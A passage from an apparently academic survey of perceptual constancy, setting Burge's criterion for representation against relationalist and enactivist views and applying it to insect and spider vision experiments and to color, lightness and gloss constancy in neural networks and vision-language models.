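Burge agrees with Hutto and Myin that covariation and function aren't enough to make a state accurate or inaccurate, but they disagree about whether vision science needs anything more. The people behind the screen were wrong by a definite amount, which is lost if their response is described only as a failure. Such errors are naturally described in terms of content. Hutto and Myin could describe the error as Egan does, as a state that a darker paper would normally cause, but then their position would have the same strengths and weaknesses as hers.

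### Seeing as a relation

*Relationalists* start from ordinary conscious seeing. They think that when you see a table, the table is part of your experience and not just its cause. Naomi Eilan defends this view against Burge in *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness*, using Bertrand Russell's notion of *acquaintance*, an awareness of a thing that comes before any judgment about it. Acquaintance is a relation between a subject and an object, so it can't exist without the object. Truth and error therefore arise only when the subject makes a judgment. Eilan extends the idea from Russell's sense data to tables and some of their properties.

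In Eilan's argument, a skeptic asks how you know that the table is rectangular, and doesn't have some other property that fits the same structural description. If your experience is merely an effect of the table, something with that other property could have caused it too, so you can't know from the experience which property the table has. Eilan admits that Burge's side has a formally adequate answer, which is that perception evolved to respond to the natural properties of things. But someone with *blindsight*, who sees nothing in part of the visual field because of brain damage but still guesses well above chance about what is there, could give the same answer. We think we are better off than that person, because the table's shape is present to us.

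This is a good reason to think that consciousness contributes something to our knowledge of the world, but a weaker reason to reject Burge's criterion, which concerns where representation begins. Eilan says that a representational account may well be right for blindsight, and that her relational theory doesn't rule out experiences also having representational content.

Illusions are harder for relationalists to explain, since a rectangular table can look square. Eilan mentions John Campbell's proposal that perceiving is a relation between a subject, an object and a point of view. This proposal explains slanted plates well, because the same round plate can look different from different places without any change in what a state represents. Hallucinations need a separate account, since they have no object.

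### Many ways of seeing, nothing seen, and blur

In the lecture that Barcellos translates, Burge gives three main reasons for rejecting relational views that do without ways of perceiving. He first argues that we can perceive any attribute in indefinitely many ways, and that vision science mostly studies these ways rather than the attributes. Campbell's points of view account for some of these ways, but they do less to explain the disagreement over the photograph of the dress. Campbell could include the condition of each person's visual system in the point of view, but the more a point of view includes, the more it resembles what Burge calls a way of perceiving.

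Burge next objects that sometimes there is nothing to perceive. Some relationalists say that a person who hallucinates is confronted with a property that nothing present has. Burge answers that the things we perceive cause our perceptions, and a property that nothing present has can't cause anything. A person can even have a perception as of a physical property that nothing has ever had, and Burge doubts that such properties exist. He thinks the relationalists have mistaken a way of perceiving for an object of perception.

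The last objection concerns blur. When a reader takes off their glasses, the page looks blurred, but it isn't smudged and doesn't seem to be. Burge concludes that the blur is a feature of the perceiving. A relationalist could agree and say that the reader now stands in a poorer relation to the page. This may be right, but explaining what makes the relation poorer requires describing the reader's eyes and visual system, not just the reader and the page.

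Burge also argues that vision science classifies states by how the visual system responds to proximal stimulation, so a perception and a hallucination can be of the same type. Eilan replies that the science classifies the mechanisms behind conscious experience, not the experience itself. She points out that Marr said work like his doesn't explain consciousness. Her reply makes relationalism compatible with the science, but it also means the science doesn't particularly support relationalism.

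### What an experiment could decide

Orlandi's theory is the easiest of these to test because Orlandi specifies what would count as a representation, namely a state that carries information about something absent or distal. Mole and Zhao report an experiment that they think refutes it. For 15 minutes, 56 participants watched a series of 400 arrays of colored disks. For half of the participants, the colors followed a hidden rule, such as a red disk always having a blue one immediately to its right. After a break, a single disk flashed for a tenth of a second, and three seconds later participants pointed to where it had been. Those who had seen the regular pairs placed it slightly closer to where its partner would have been, though they showed no awareness of the rule.

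Mole and Zhao conclude that the visual system had stored information about an absent disk and used it to produce an experience. They prefer the interpretation that people experienced that disk as missing. But three seconds is long enough for memory to shift the location after visual processing has ended. Mole and Zhao deny that this would save Orlandi's account, but an experiment in which people compared the disk they saw with a visible marker as the disk appeared would be more convincing.

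It is harder to think of an experiment that would decide between Burge's view and Hutto and Myin's, because both sides can agree about which features of the environment people's responses follow. The most useful evidence for deciding between Burge and relationalists would come from vision without consciousness. Blindsighted people can guess some colors accurately, but this might only show that they are sensitive to the wavelengths reaching the eye. If their guesses still matched the surface's color when the lighting changed, constancy would not require conscious seeing. That would support Burge's claim that perception can be objective without consciousness, though Eilan could accept it. If constancy disappeared along with consciousness, Burge would have much more to explain.

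## Constancy in insects, spiders and other invertebrates

If perceiving requires neither language nor concepts, a very small brain may be enough for it. In a 2014 talk, Burge concludes that the simplest animals known to have perceptual constancies are certain arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. According to Pfeffer and Wolf's *Arthropod spatial cognition* (2020), a worker honeybee's brain has fewer than a million neurons, about a hundred-thousandth of the human number.

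Perceptual constancy is a low threshold for representation, but Burge doesn't credit arthropods with representation for everything impressive they do. He thinks bees and spiders perceive, yet he denies that many ants represent space when they find their way home. Even within a single bee, he counts some abilities as representational and others not. Schwarz takes him to hold that honeybee vision mostly lacks constancies, but the remarks Schwarz quotes concern bees flying fast along a route. In the lecture that Barcellos translates, Burge names bees among the animals that tend to have color constancy.

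### Bees under changing light

Honeybees have three types of color receptor, as people do, but theirs respond best to ultraviolet, blue and green. *Colour constancy in insects* (Chittka, Faruq and colleagues, 2014) describes a test from the 1960s in which Mazokhin-Porshnyakov trained bees to land on yellow paper among gray ones. He then lit a gray paper through a yellow filter, so that it reflected the same spectrum as the yellow paper in sunlight. The bees still chose the yellow paper.

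In 1981 Neumeyer trained honeybees to recognize one of nine blue and yellow papers and then changed the color of the light. The bees compensated well for most of the changes and only partly for a few. Werner, Menzel and Wehrhahn ran a more demanding test in 1988. They arranged 13 colored glass filters and some black squares in a checkerboard and lit it from behind with ultraviolet, blue and green lamps. After training bees to fly to one filter, they changed the balance of the lamps so that a different filter sent out exactly the light the training filter had sent out before.

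Suppose, ignoring ultraviolet, that the training filter lets through 40 percent of the blue light and 60 percent of the green, while the other filter lets through 20 and 60 percent. With both lamps at 100 units, the training filter sends out 40 units of blue and 60 of green. If the blue lamp doubles in strength, the training filter sends out 80 and 60, and the other filter sends out 40 and 60, as the training filter did before. A bee without color constancy should then switch to the other filter. After most changes of light, the bees kept choosing the training filter with high accuracy, though they coped with some changes better than others.

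Von Kries adaptation probably doesn't explain everything, although halving the gain of the blue receptors would solve the bee's problem in this example. Neumeyer found that bees chose correctly as soon as the light changed and that their accuracy stayed the same throughout a two-minute test, whereas color adaptation in a similar setting was slow. Werner later found that bees did worse with fewer colored filters and better when she added filters at the edge of their view, even 100 degrees away from the target. Those filters should not affect the receptors that face the target, unless the bee has just turned. The bees also could not compare the target with its immediate surroundings, because black squares look the same under any lighting.

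Bees would benefit from better color constancy than they seem to have. Chittka and colleagues describe a simulation of bees foraging in 100 meadows, using the measured reflectances of real flowers and realistic amounts of nectar. On a scale where a color-blind bee scores 0 and a bee with perfect constancy scores 100, a bee with color vision but no constancy scored only about 20. Adding receptor adaptation increased the nectar it collected by a further 15 percent. Combining adaptation with the assumption that the brightest patch is white worked best, but still fell far short of perfect constancy.

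Chittka and colleagues conclude that real bees compensate only partially for the color of the light, and that nobody has shown that they discount it completely. In one experiment, bumblebees learned to choose one color under one light and the opposite color under another, which they could not have done without registering the light. Registering the light is consistent with Burge's account, because people can also see that a room is dim while seeing that the paper in it is white.

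Some of the evidence Burge himself cites is more awkward for his view. He counts certain color constancies in bumblebees as perception, although they arise in the retina with almost no processing. But he also says that general-purpose filtering isn't constancy, and a camera with automatic white balance rescales its color channels in much the same way as the bee's retina. Werner's results with distant filters give him a better reason to call bees perceivers, because they suggest that bees use the whole scene to allow for the lighting.

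Fruit flies have a simpler way of dealing with changes in brightness. An even drop in light leaves an object's contrast with its background unchanged, but if the drop is sudden, the fly's contrast-sensitive neurons respond too weakly because they haven't had time to adapt. Ketkar, Silies and colleagues reported in 2020 that another type of neuron, which signals luminance, corrects for this. Without its signal, the flies no longer responded consistently to the same contrast. This correction doesn't separate surfaces from lighting, since a shadow can produce the same contrast as a dark object, so Burge could reasonably class it as registration.

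### Finding distance and size by moving

In 1988 Lehrer, Srinivasan, Zhang and Horridge trained honeybees to find sugar water on an artificial flower at a particular height, among others at different heights. They kept changing the flowers' sizes and positions, so the bees could not rely on the size or position of an image. The bees still chose the right height, apparently by using the speed at which images moved across their eyes. For a bee flying at speed *v*, a flower at a distance *D* directly below moves past at an angular speed of about *v*/*D*. At 50 centimeters per second, that is 5 radians per second for a flower 10 centimeters away and 2.5 for one 20 centimeters away.

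Horridge, Zhang and Lehrer reported in 1992 that bees can also learn to choose targets by their real size at different distances. This meets the textbook definition of size constancy, but a bee might be able to do it without estimating distance at all. A small disk of width *S* fills an angle of about *S*/*D*, so the time its image takes to pass a point in the bee's view is

(S/D) / (v/D) = S/v

A bee flying at a steady speed could tell the size of a disk just from how long it takes to pass it. At 50 centimeters per second, a disk 5 centimeters wide takes a tenth of a second to pass, whether it is near or far. This method is specific to size and depends on the disk keeping still, so it is more like Burge's formation laws than like a filter.

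Locusts sway from side to side before they jump. If a locust's head moves 1 centimeter and the target is 10 centimeters away, the target's direction shifts by about 0.1 radians. Dividing the movement by the shift gives the distance, 1/0.1 = 10 centimeters. Wallace in 1959 and Sobel in 1990 moved the target while the locust was swaying. If the target moves half a centimeter opposite to the head, the shift is 0.15 radians and the same calculation gives only 6.7 centimeters. Locusts did jump too short when the target moved against the head.

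The locust is a better example for Burge than people judging distance by the convergence of their eyes. Convergence gives the right distance even if the target is moving, but the locust's swaying gives it only if the target stays still. The locust's visual system relies on targets in its environment usually staying still, and it misjudges distance in predictable ways when they move.

Praying mantises judge distance by comparing the images in their two eyes. Rossel showed in 1983 that prisms in front of the eyes made mantises misjudge when prey was within reach. Nityananda, Read and colleagues later fitted mantises with colored glasses so that each eye saw a different image on a screen. The mantises struck when the images simulated prey 2.5 centimeters in front of them, although the screen was out of reach.

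The same group then varied the prey's simulated distance and image size separately. A mantis with size constancy should have preferred prey of a certain physical size at every distance, but the group found no evidence of this preference. The mantis has information about both distance and visual angle but apparently doesn't combine them to get size. This result shows that researchers can look for a constancy in a simple animal and fail to find it. On Burge's view, whether the mantis still perceives distance depends on whether he is right to treat getting distance from two eyes as a constancy.

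There is good evidence that cuttlefish, which are mollusks, also use both eyes to judge distance. Feord, Wardill and colleagues reported in 2020 that cuttlefish wearing colored glasses changed their distance from a screen according to where the two images made a virtual shrimp appear. This doesn't show that cuttlefish have color or size constancy.

### Jumping spiders

Jumping spiders hunt by sight, and some plan their routes to prey. In 1997 Tarsitano and Jackson placed spiders of the genus *Portia* on a platform from which they could see prey and two raised routes, only one of which led all the way to the prey. To reach either route, a spider had to climb down and lose sight of the prey. The spiders still chose the complete route more often than the broken one.

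A simple routine might explain part of this. Tarsitano and Andrew suggested in 1999 that the spider scans back along a route from the prey and looks away when it reaches a gap. It would then look mostly at the complete route and set off toward its beginning. But the spider must still retain something after it climbs down, or it could not continue once the prey was out of sight.

The East African spider *Evarcha culicivora* prefers mosquitoes that have recently fed on blood, and in prey-choice experiments with motionless lures it can identify them by sight. This would count as constancy only if the spider recognized the same prey through large changes in distance and viewing angle.

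The best evidence that jumping spiders have a perceptual constancy may come from their leaps. Nagata and colleagues reported in 2012 that the spider *Hasarius adansoni* judges distance partly by how blurred an image is on one layer of its retina. Red light comes into focus at a different depth in the eye from green light, which changes the amount of blur. The spiders jumped accurately in green light but fell short in red. As with the locusts, unusual conditions cause a specific kind of error.

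Schwarz uses the spider's detours against Burge. The spider still seems to represent where its prey is when the prey is out of sight, and Schwarz thinks Burge has to call this perception because he allows spiders no other kind of representation. But Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, says that perception always comes with short-term perceptual memory and anticipation, even in "very simple animal psychologies". He also counts some maps used for navigation as representations that are neither perceptual nor conceptual. So he can say that the spider remembers its prey without perceiving it.

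In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers attributes beliefs, desires and planning to navigating insects and spiders. Burge denies that these animals have beliefs, because he thinks beliefs have propositional structure. Pfeffer and Wolf treat it as an open question whether any arthropod has an internal representation of the world and its own place in it.

### Ants on stilts

A desert ant relies on path integration to get home across bare ground. It gets its direction mainly from patterns of polarized light in the sky. If it walks a distance *s* at an angle θ from east, it adds *s* cos θ to its eastward total and *s* sin θ to its northward total. The way home is the reverse of the vector formed by these two totals.

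In 2006 Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf tested whether ants measure distance by their steps. They let ants walk 10 meters along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder they lengthened some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristles, shortened other ants' legs, and let the ants go home along another channel. Ants with normal legs began to search for the nest after about 10 meters, those on stilts after about 15, and those with shortened legs after less than 6. If an ant takes 1,000 steps of 1 centimeter on the way out, the same number of 1.5-centimeter steps on the way home takes it 15 meters. When ants later walked both ways on their altered legs, they judged the distance about correctly.

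Burge can explain this without saying that the ant misrepresented where the nest was. The ant registered its steps correctly and took the same number home, but the steps had become longer. He therefore counts this kind of path integration as computation without representation.

Another experiment makes Burge's view harder to defend. In 2001 Wohlgemuth, Ronacher and Wehner trained desert ants to walk to a feeder over steep hills and then tested them on flat ground. The ants searched for the nest at roughly the horizontal distance, not the longer distance they had walked. On a 60-degree slope, 10 meters of walking covers only 5 meters of horizontal ground (10 × cos 60°), so the ants must somehow correct for the slope. Very different amounts of walking can therefore produce the same measure of ground distance. The correction is specific to one feature of the environment, which Burge usually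 takes as a mark of perceptual constancy.

Burge could reply that the ant also registers slope and only combines it with its steps. But judging distance by the convergence of the eyes also involves calculating from signals about the body, so path integration raises the same difficulty for him as the fly that allows for its own turning.

Honeybees in flight fit his view better. They use the amount of image motion to estimate how far they have flown. Srinivasan and colleagues reported in 2000 that after flying a few meters through a narrow patterned tunnel, bees signaled to their nestmates that the food was more than a hundred meters away. The walls were so close that their image moved very fast across the bees' eyes. A bee with constancy for flight distance would have allowed for how close the walls were.

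### Do bees see objects or just cues?

Horridge, who helped discover how bees judge distance and size, later argued that they detect only a few simple cues in a pattern and don't put together shapes. These cues include the amount of edge in an area, the average direction of the edges and the position of a colored patch, and bees learn which ones go with a reward. After he trained bees to tell two patterns apart, they often accepted a very different new pattern if it had the cue they had learned.

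Other research supports this kind of caution by showing that bees can give the answer researchers expect using a method the researchers did not intend. *Illusional Perspective across Humans and Bees* (Gatto, Loukola and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which honeybees seemed to choose displays by the number of shapes but were using features such as the total length of the edges.

Honeybees tend to use the overall arrangement of a pattern first, even when its details would also give the answer. This is better evidence against a purely local account of bee vision than their responses to illusions. When notched shapes suggest a rectangle that isn't there, people see its edges, and some trained bees respond to the direction of those edges too. But cells that respond to the direction of edges could produce this result, and Horridge's theory already includes direction as a cue. Honeybees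 also misjudge a target's size because of what surrounds it, as people do in the Ebbinghaus illusion, though not when the experimenters restrict how they can view it. Gatto and colleagues warn that similar choices don't prove that bees see these figures as people do.

Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka reported stronger evidence in 2020. They trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres in the light, with a clear cover that kept the bees from touching them. One shape came with sugar water and the other with a bitter liquid. In the dark, where the bees could touch the objects but not see them, they spent more time on the shape that had come with sugar water. Bees that had learned by touch in the dark also recognized the rewarded shape by sight.

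Something the bees learned through one sense must therefore have been available to the other, although light on the eye and pressure on the legs or antennae are very different stimuli. The bees could have used a simpler cue than the whole shape of a cube or sphere, such as whether the object had sharp edges. But a sharp edge that an animal can both see and feel is a feature of the object, so this explanation also fits Burge's view that bees perceive.

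Even if Horridge is right about shape, bees' constancies for color, distance or size can still qualify them as perceivers by Burge's criterion. The table compares the main cases.

| Capacity | Evidence | Simplest explanation | Verdict under Burge's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color constancy in bees | Bees return to the training color as soon as the light changes, but compensate imperfectly | Receptor adaptation and comparisons across the scene | Perception |
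| Distance and size in bees | Bees choose flowers by height and targets by real size | Image speed, and the time an image takes to pass | Perception |
| Distance in locusts | Locusts misjudge jumps when the target moves as they sway | Head movement divided by the shift in the target's direction | Probably perception |
| Stereo vision in mantises | Mantises strike at virtual prey but show no size constancy | A certain difference between the two images triggers a strike | Perception only if distance from two eyes counts as a constancy |
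| Distance and detours in jumping spiders | Spiders jump short in red light and choose routes that lead to hidden prey | Blur on the retina, and a scanning routine with some memory | Probably perception of distance; the detours alone don't settle it |
| Luminance correction in fruit flies | Responses to the same contrast stay constant after sudden dimming | A brightness signal that rescales the response | Probably registration |
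| Path integration in desert ants | Ants on stilts go too far; ants trained over hills search at the ground distance | A step count with a correction for slope | Registration, according to Burge, though the hills make this doubtful |
| Recognition across touch and sight in bumblebees | Bees recognize by one sense a shape they learned by the other | A simple cue, such as sharp edges, that both senses detect | Probably perception |

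## Learned invariance and constancy in neural networks

Researchers have trained neural networks to name the color of an object under lights not used in training, and some of these networks score at least as high as people. It is hard to tell whether a network that gives consistent answers has constancy in Burge's sense or has merely become insensitive to part of its input.

### How a network becomes insensitive to a change

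A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a signal. During training, an algorithm changes the weights little by little to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how far the outputs are from what the designers want.

Suppose *x* is an image, *T* is a change to it, such as a shift to the right, and *f* is the network. The network has *invariance* to the change if

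f(T(x)) = f(x)

and *equivariance* if its output changes in step with the input:

f(T(x)) = T(f(x))

A network that labels pictures "cat" should be invariant to shifts, because the correct label doesn't depend on where the cat is in the picture, but one that traces the cat's outline should be equivariant, because the outline has to move with the cat.

Designers can build some invariance into a network. In a *convolutional* network, units at different places share weights, so the network applies one small filter across the whole image. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor, for instance, turns the row 0, 0, 3, 7, 0, 0 into 0, 3, 4, −7, 0. If the pattern moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 3, 7, 0 and the output becomes 0, 0, 3, 4, −7, so the output pattern also moves one place. *Pooling* then summarizes a group of outputs, for example by keeping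 only the largest. The largest is 4 in both cases, so the pooled output is invariant to the shift.

Networks have to learn most other invariances from examples. One technique, *augmentation*, adds altered copies of the training images. A *contrastive* objective uses altered copies without any labels. It rewards the network for giving similar outputs to two copies of the same image and different outputs to different images. If *a* is the similarity between the outputs for two copies, and *b* and *c* are the similarities between the first copy and two other images, a common form of the loss is

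loss = −ln( eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ) )

When all three similarities are 0, the loss is 1.10. Raising *a* to 2 cuts it to 0.24.

The invariance a network learns depends on how the designers alter the copies. If they change the colors at random, the network will tend to give a red mug and a blue mug the same output. It is then invariant to color, which is nearly the opposite of color constancy.

### Two pixels under a brighter light

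Brightness can cause the same trouble less obviously. Suppose a network divides every pixel value by the image's mean. Surfaces with reflectances of 0.2 and 0.4 under 50 units of light produce pixel values of 10 and 20. Their mean is 15, so the outputs are 0.67 and 1.33. Doubling the light doubles both the pixel values and their mean, so the outputs stay the same, as they would under any other uniform light.

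If the light stays at 50 units but the surfaces are replaced with ones that reflect twice as much, 0.4 and 0.8, the pixels are again 20 and 40, and the outputs are again 0.67 and 1.33. The division has removed the change of surface along with the change of light. Constancy requires the output to stay the same when only the light changes and to differ when the surface changes. A network that outputs 7 for every image is invariant to every change, including changes of surface, so it has no constancy.

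The gray-world method in human vision has the same arithmetic limitation, because it also divides by an average. No method could do better in this example, since both scenes send the eye exactly the same light. Dividing by the mean works only where average reflectance varies little from scene to scene, so that a brighter image is usually the result of brighter light.

But people don't rely on the division alone. Division would give the same average shade to Gilchrist and Jacobsen's all-white and all-black rooms, yet people told the rooms apart, apparently by their contrast. If Burge wants to say that people have lightness constancy and the dividing network doesn't, he has to appeal to this further processing.

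### A test for machines

Burge's account of animal perception suggests five things to look for in a network:

1. Some state of the network goes with a specific distal attribute, such as the reflectance of a surface.
2. The state stays the same while the input changes a great deal.
3. The processing is particular to that attribute, unlike general filtering.
4. The network makes mistakes that resemble illusions.
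5. The system uses the state for something.

On Burge's view, a network could meet all five conditions without representing anything, so the test can only pick out systems that might need an explanation in terms of accuracy.

Researchers can also easily overestimate how well a network meets the last condition. They often *decode* an attribute by training a second, simpler program to read it from the activity of the network's units. If the program succeeds, the activity carries the information, but the network itself may not use it.

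### Whether training can supply a function

Natural selection explains why animals have constancy mechanisms, and many philosophers think it also gives those mechanisms their functions. Training a neural network is similar in that the algorithm changes the weights to reduce the loss, so a trained network has its weights partly because of what they do. Dretske held that an individual's learning can supply functions, as evolution can.

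If training supplies functions, they depend on the loss. A network penalized for getting surface colors wrong plausibly has the function of indicating surface color. A network trained to compress pictures and predict their pixels has at most the function of modeling pictures, even if it learns to separate glossy surfaces from matte ones.

Like the second network, our visual systems never had access to the right answers about surfaces, as Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) point out in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*. These systems had to pick up what they could from stimulation, over evolution or a lifetime. But an animal that misjudges real things may go hungry, so selection depends on those things as well as on the stimulation.

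One could object that engineers choose the loss, which makes a network's function as derivative as a speedometer's. But a breeder chooses which dogs to keep, and this doesn't make a bloodhound's sense of smell any less its own. (The comparison isn't perfect, since dogs could smell before there were breeders.)

Most of the networks discussed below learned from rendered scenes, in which a surface is a set of numbers in a program. These networks never had contact with a real surface, which makes the problem worse if Burge's anti-individualism is right.

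This matters more for Schulte's theory than for Burge's. If training counts as selection, Schulte's theory implies that some quite small networks may already have representations. Burge denies that any function, evolved or trained, is enough to give a state accuracy conditions.

### Networks that name an object's color

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, rendered 446,400 images of a room with an object floating in it. Each object had one of 2,115 shapes and the reflectance of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, which are standard color samples, and each scene was lit by one of 279 natural lights. The network received simulated responses of the three human cone types and had to identify the chip. Changes of light often shifted the object's color in the image by more than the difference between neighboring chips, so the network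 could succeed only by accounting for the light.

The simplest network, DeepCC, had three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. The researchers tested it under four new lights, two of them outside the range of the training lights. It identified the median chip correctly in 80 percent of images, where guessing would succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time. Its median color constancy index was 1, a perfect score. A network of the same design trained under a single light almost never identified the right chip.

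Flachot and colleagues describe DeepCC as better than human because its constancy index was above 0.83 in three quarters of cases, and experiments on people rarely find higher values. But this index treats memory errors as failures of constancy, and the network had nothing to remember. Some of its advantage may therefore come from how researchers measure constancy.

DeepCC's errors are more informative. When the researchers removed six colored patches from the back wall, the median index fell to 0.62. When they left the patches in but gave them the colors they would have under a standard white light, it fell to 0.22. When they put an object lit by a colored light into a room lit by the standard one, the index dropped below zero, and DeepCC did about as badly as the network trained under one light. It had treated the tint of the light as part of the object's color, much as people behind Gilchrist's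 screen attributed a shadow to the paper.

This processing goes beyond rescaling the whole image. A gray-world estimate followed by von Kries scaling had a median index of 0.48. Even scaling by the true color of the light reached only 0.65, because light bounces between the walls and the object, so it varies from place to place. DeepCC presumably corrects colors locally.

To find where in the network constancy arises, the researchers trained a linear decoder on each of the five layers. The index rose almost steadily from the first layer to the last. Without the colored patches, it rose about as fast up to the second layer and then much more slowly. None of the networks could adapt to a light over time, as human receptors do, so receptor adaptation isn't necessary for color constancy.

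DeepCC's average index was 0.86 under a yellow light but only 0.64 under a red one. People also seem to compensate better for the blue and yellow shifts typical of daylight. The similarities between colors in DeepCC's fourth layer closely matched the human arrangement of the Munsell chips, although training had treated every wrong chip as equally wrong. Larger networks scored higher but arranged the colors quite differently, so good color constancy doesn't require a human-like color space.

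DeepCC does fairly well on the first four conditions, at least inside its one room. It does worst on use, because it picks a chip and does nothing with the result. The same is true of the later network of Heidari-Gorji and colleagues, which predicts the reflectance at every pixel without first estimating the light.

### Shadows, contrast and grain

A network can achieve constancy using different cues from those people use. Flachot and colleagues also ran their lightness-matching experiment on a network that had learned to separate reflectance from illumination in about 121,000 rendered scenes. Its Thouless ratio was 0.79, compared with 0.32 for people. People had relied mostly on local contrast, but removing that cue did not significantly affect the network. Removing the shadows from the floor made the network perform much worse, and it then treated the brightly lit patch as a lighter surface.

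Burge's criterion doesn't require a perceiver to use particular cues. If anything, relying on shadows looks more like separating surface from light than relying on local contrast does.

A follow-up experiment is less encouraging. Many graphics programs trace simulated rays of light, which leaves shadowed areas slightly grainier than bright ones. The network could learn to use this grain as a sign of dim light, while the grain made no difference to people's performance. If a network relies on the grain, we have reason to suspect that its states are about images rather than surfaces, because the grain belongs to the picture and not to the scene it shows. This holds even though a formation law only has to suit its environment, and grain does go with shadow in ray-traced pictures.

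Illusions provide another check. For example, a gray dot looks darker on a light background than on a dark one. The standard explanation is that this is a side effect of comparing luminance across edges. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, reported no known case of a network with this illusion. More recently, Flachot and colleagues cite preliminary work in which a wide range of networks produce lightness illusions.

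### Gloss without labels

A surface looks glossy because of its mirror-like reflections, but these also change with its shape and the lighting. Storrs and colleagues trained ten networks on 10,000 rendered pictures of bumpy surfaces, about half of them glossy, under six kinds of natural lighting. Without labels, each network learned to compress a picture into ten numbers and use them to help predict its pixels.

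Using those ten numbers, a linear decoder could tell glossy from matte in 99.3 percent of new pictures. It did about as well, at 99.4 percent, with networks trained on the correct labels. The lighting and the depth of the bumps were easier to decode from the networks trained without labels.

The networks without labels also matched human gloss perception more closely. Twenty people rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces, and the gloss values from the networks without labels accounted for 84 percent of the variance in the ratings, compared with 73 percent for the actual reflectance and 40 percent for the networks with labels. People often see a bumpier surface as glossier even when the material is the same. The networks without labels predicted the general pattern of these errors in 18 of 20 sequences of increasingly bumpy surfaces, while the networks with labels mostly predicted the opposite.

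Training on natural images can also lead a network to make some of the same errors as people. On 40 pairs of pictures that showed the same material with different bumps or lighting, the networks trained without labels predicted people's errors with a correlation of 0.70. For a network trained to recognize objects in 1.2 million images, the correlation was 0.64.

Storrs and colleagues also tested whether their networks use the information about gloss. They shifted the ten numbers in the direction that the decoder associated with gloss, and had the networks generate new pictures from the shifted numbers. People ranked these pictures as steadily glossier. The numbers therefore affect the network's output, though that output consists only of pictures.

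The networks failed to lower their gloss values when the researchers slid the highlights sideways so that they no longer fitted the bumps. People see gloss only when the highlights fit the shape of the surface. The networks' values did fall when the highlights became smaller, blurrier or fainter. This suggests that the networks respond to the look of the highlights more than to the material.

A network making the same errors as people is weaker evidence of constancy than it seems. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged the gloss of 3,888 images that combined 36 shapes, 36 lighting environments and three viewpoints. One person's judgments typically correlated at 0.86 with the average of the others', but the average judgments correlated at only 0.52 with the true reflectance.

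The researchers then trained some networks on the human judgments and others on the true reflectance. The smallest network applied a single filter across the image and kept only its strongest response. Its output had a correlation of 0.65 with the human judgments, higher than that of any network trained on reflectance. The best of those reached a correlation of about 0.9 with the true reflectance but less than 0.5 with the human judgments.

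The single filter responds mainly to a bright blob with a darker surround and to diagonal streaks. It reproduces many human errors, even though it doesn't separate the surface from the lighting. Some agreement was expected because the filter was learned from human answers, but it took surprisingly little processing. In a three-layer network, a decoder for human gloss judgments reached a correlation of 0.64 at the first layer and 0.79 at the third.

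These results suggest that people judge gloss in pictures largely by simple features of the highlights. Burge can accept this, because a visual system needs only some constancies to represent. But if people judge gloss this way, human-like errors about gloss are poor evidence that a machine has a constancy.

### Asking a model about a picture

Vision-language models take pictures along with text and answer in words, so researchers can give them much the same tasks as people. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 236 experiments on 155 models, although its introduction gives 253 experiments, which matches the total in its list of materials. Most of the materials were photographs or videos, and some came from classic psychology experiments.

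The models averaged 72 percent on shape constancy, 59 percent on color and 58 percent on size. Only the gap between shape and the other two was statistically reliable. Sun and colleagues suggest that simple geometric shortcuts are enough for shape, while color and size depend on the wider scene. But the shape questions may also have been easier, and the main text gives no human scores for comparison. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. The top scores were above 90 percent and came from models such as GPT-4o, which newer ones have since replaced.

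In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) tested 420 people and 12 models with public weights, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4. In the basic task, they showed a reference object and two others that differed from it in shape or lighting, and asked which of the two was made of the same material as the reference. People were right 80.2 percent of the time, and the best model, a version of Qwen3.8, 77.0 percent. An older model, LLaVA-1.6, performed at chance.

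The overall scores don't show how performance depended on what changed. Qwen3.8 scored 79.9 percent and people 77.3 percent when the lighting changed, but Qwen3.8 fell to 74.1 percent and people rose to 83.1 percent when the shape changed. This fits the idea that a constancy involves allowing for a particular kind of variation, since Qwen3.8 copes with light about as well as people do but has more trouble separating material from shape. The lighting environments that made objects look glossier to people also led Qwen3.8 to call them glossier.

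Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also conclude that models can use extra pictures as context. But the gains were on the fifth of trials where each model had scored lowest, and scores on trials chosen this way are likely to improve somewhat on any retest. Qwen3.8's overall accuracy fell slightly with the extra pictures.

Another task gives more reason to doubt that the model's answers draw on a single view of the material. The questions were whether two objects were the same material, which was glossier and which was more metallic. Among pairs with different material properties, when people reported a difference in both gloss and metallic look, they still called the materials the same 14 percent of the time, compared with 39.5 percent for Qwen3.8. The model's answers about appearance seem to influence its answers about material less than people's do.

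A correct answer shows that the model got enough information from the picture, the question and its training, but not how it reached the answer. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a street and answers that the far car is as big as the near one. It may have combined image size with distance, or it may have relied on cars usually being about the same size. Adding a toy car close enough to the camera that its image is as large as that of a real car farther away would help to separate these explanations. Wrong answers are hard to interpret too, because the part of the model that processes pictures may carry information that the part that produces text doesn't use.

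Sun and colleagues distinguish "functional" constancy, which they describe as genuine invariance to physical changes, from a merely "correlational" kind that comes from the coverage of the training data. Burge could not draw the line quite there, because human formation laws also depend on which properties usually occur together. A better test would be whether the model still succeeds with combinations of surface and light that were absent from its training data, and whether it uses the relevant internal state in answering. To test for use, researchers could change the internal states that correlate with gloss in a vision-language model, as Storrs and colleagues did in their gloss networks, and check whether the model's answers about gloss change while its answers about the lighting stay the same.

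## Texture, viewpoint and adversarial failures in vision networks

Critics often argue that vision networks succeed by picking up patterns in images rather than by tracking properties of objects. If so, a network could do well on ordinary photographs, and even on some tests of constancy, with nothing more than elaborate sensory registration. The evidence comes mainly from mistakes. Networks have classified objects by texture rather than shape, failed to recognize familiar things in odd poses, and changed their answers after image alterations that people hardly notice.

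### A cat with an elephant's skin

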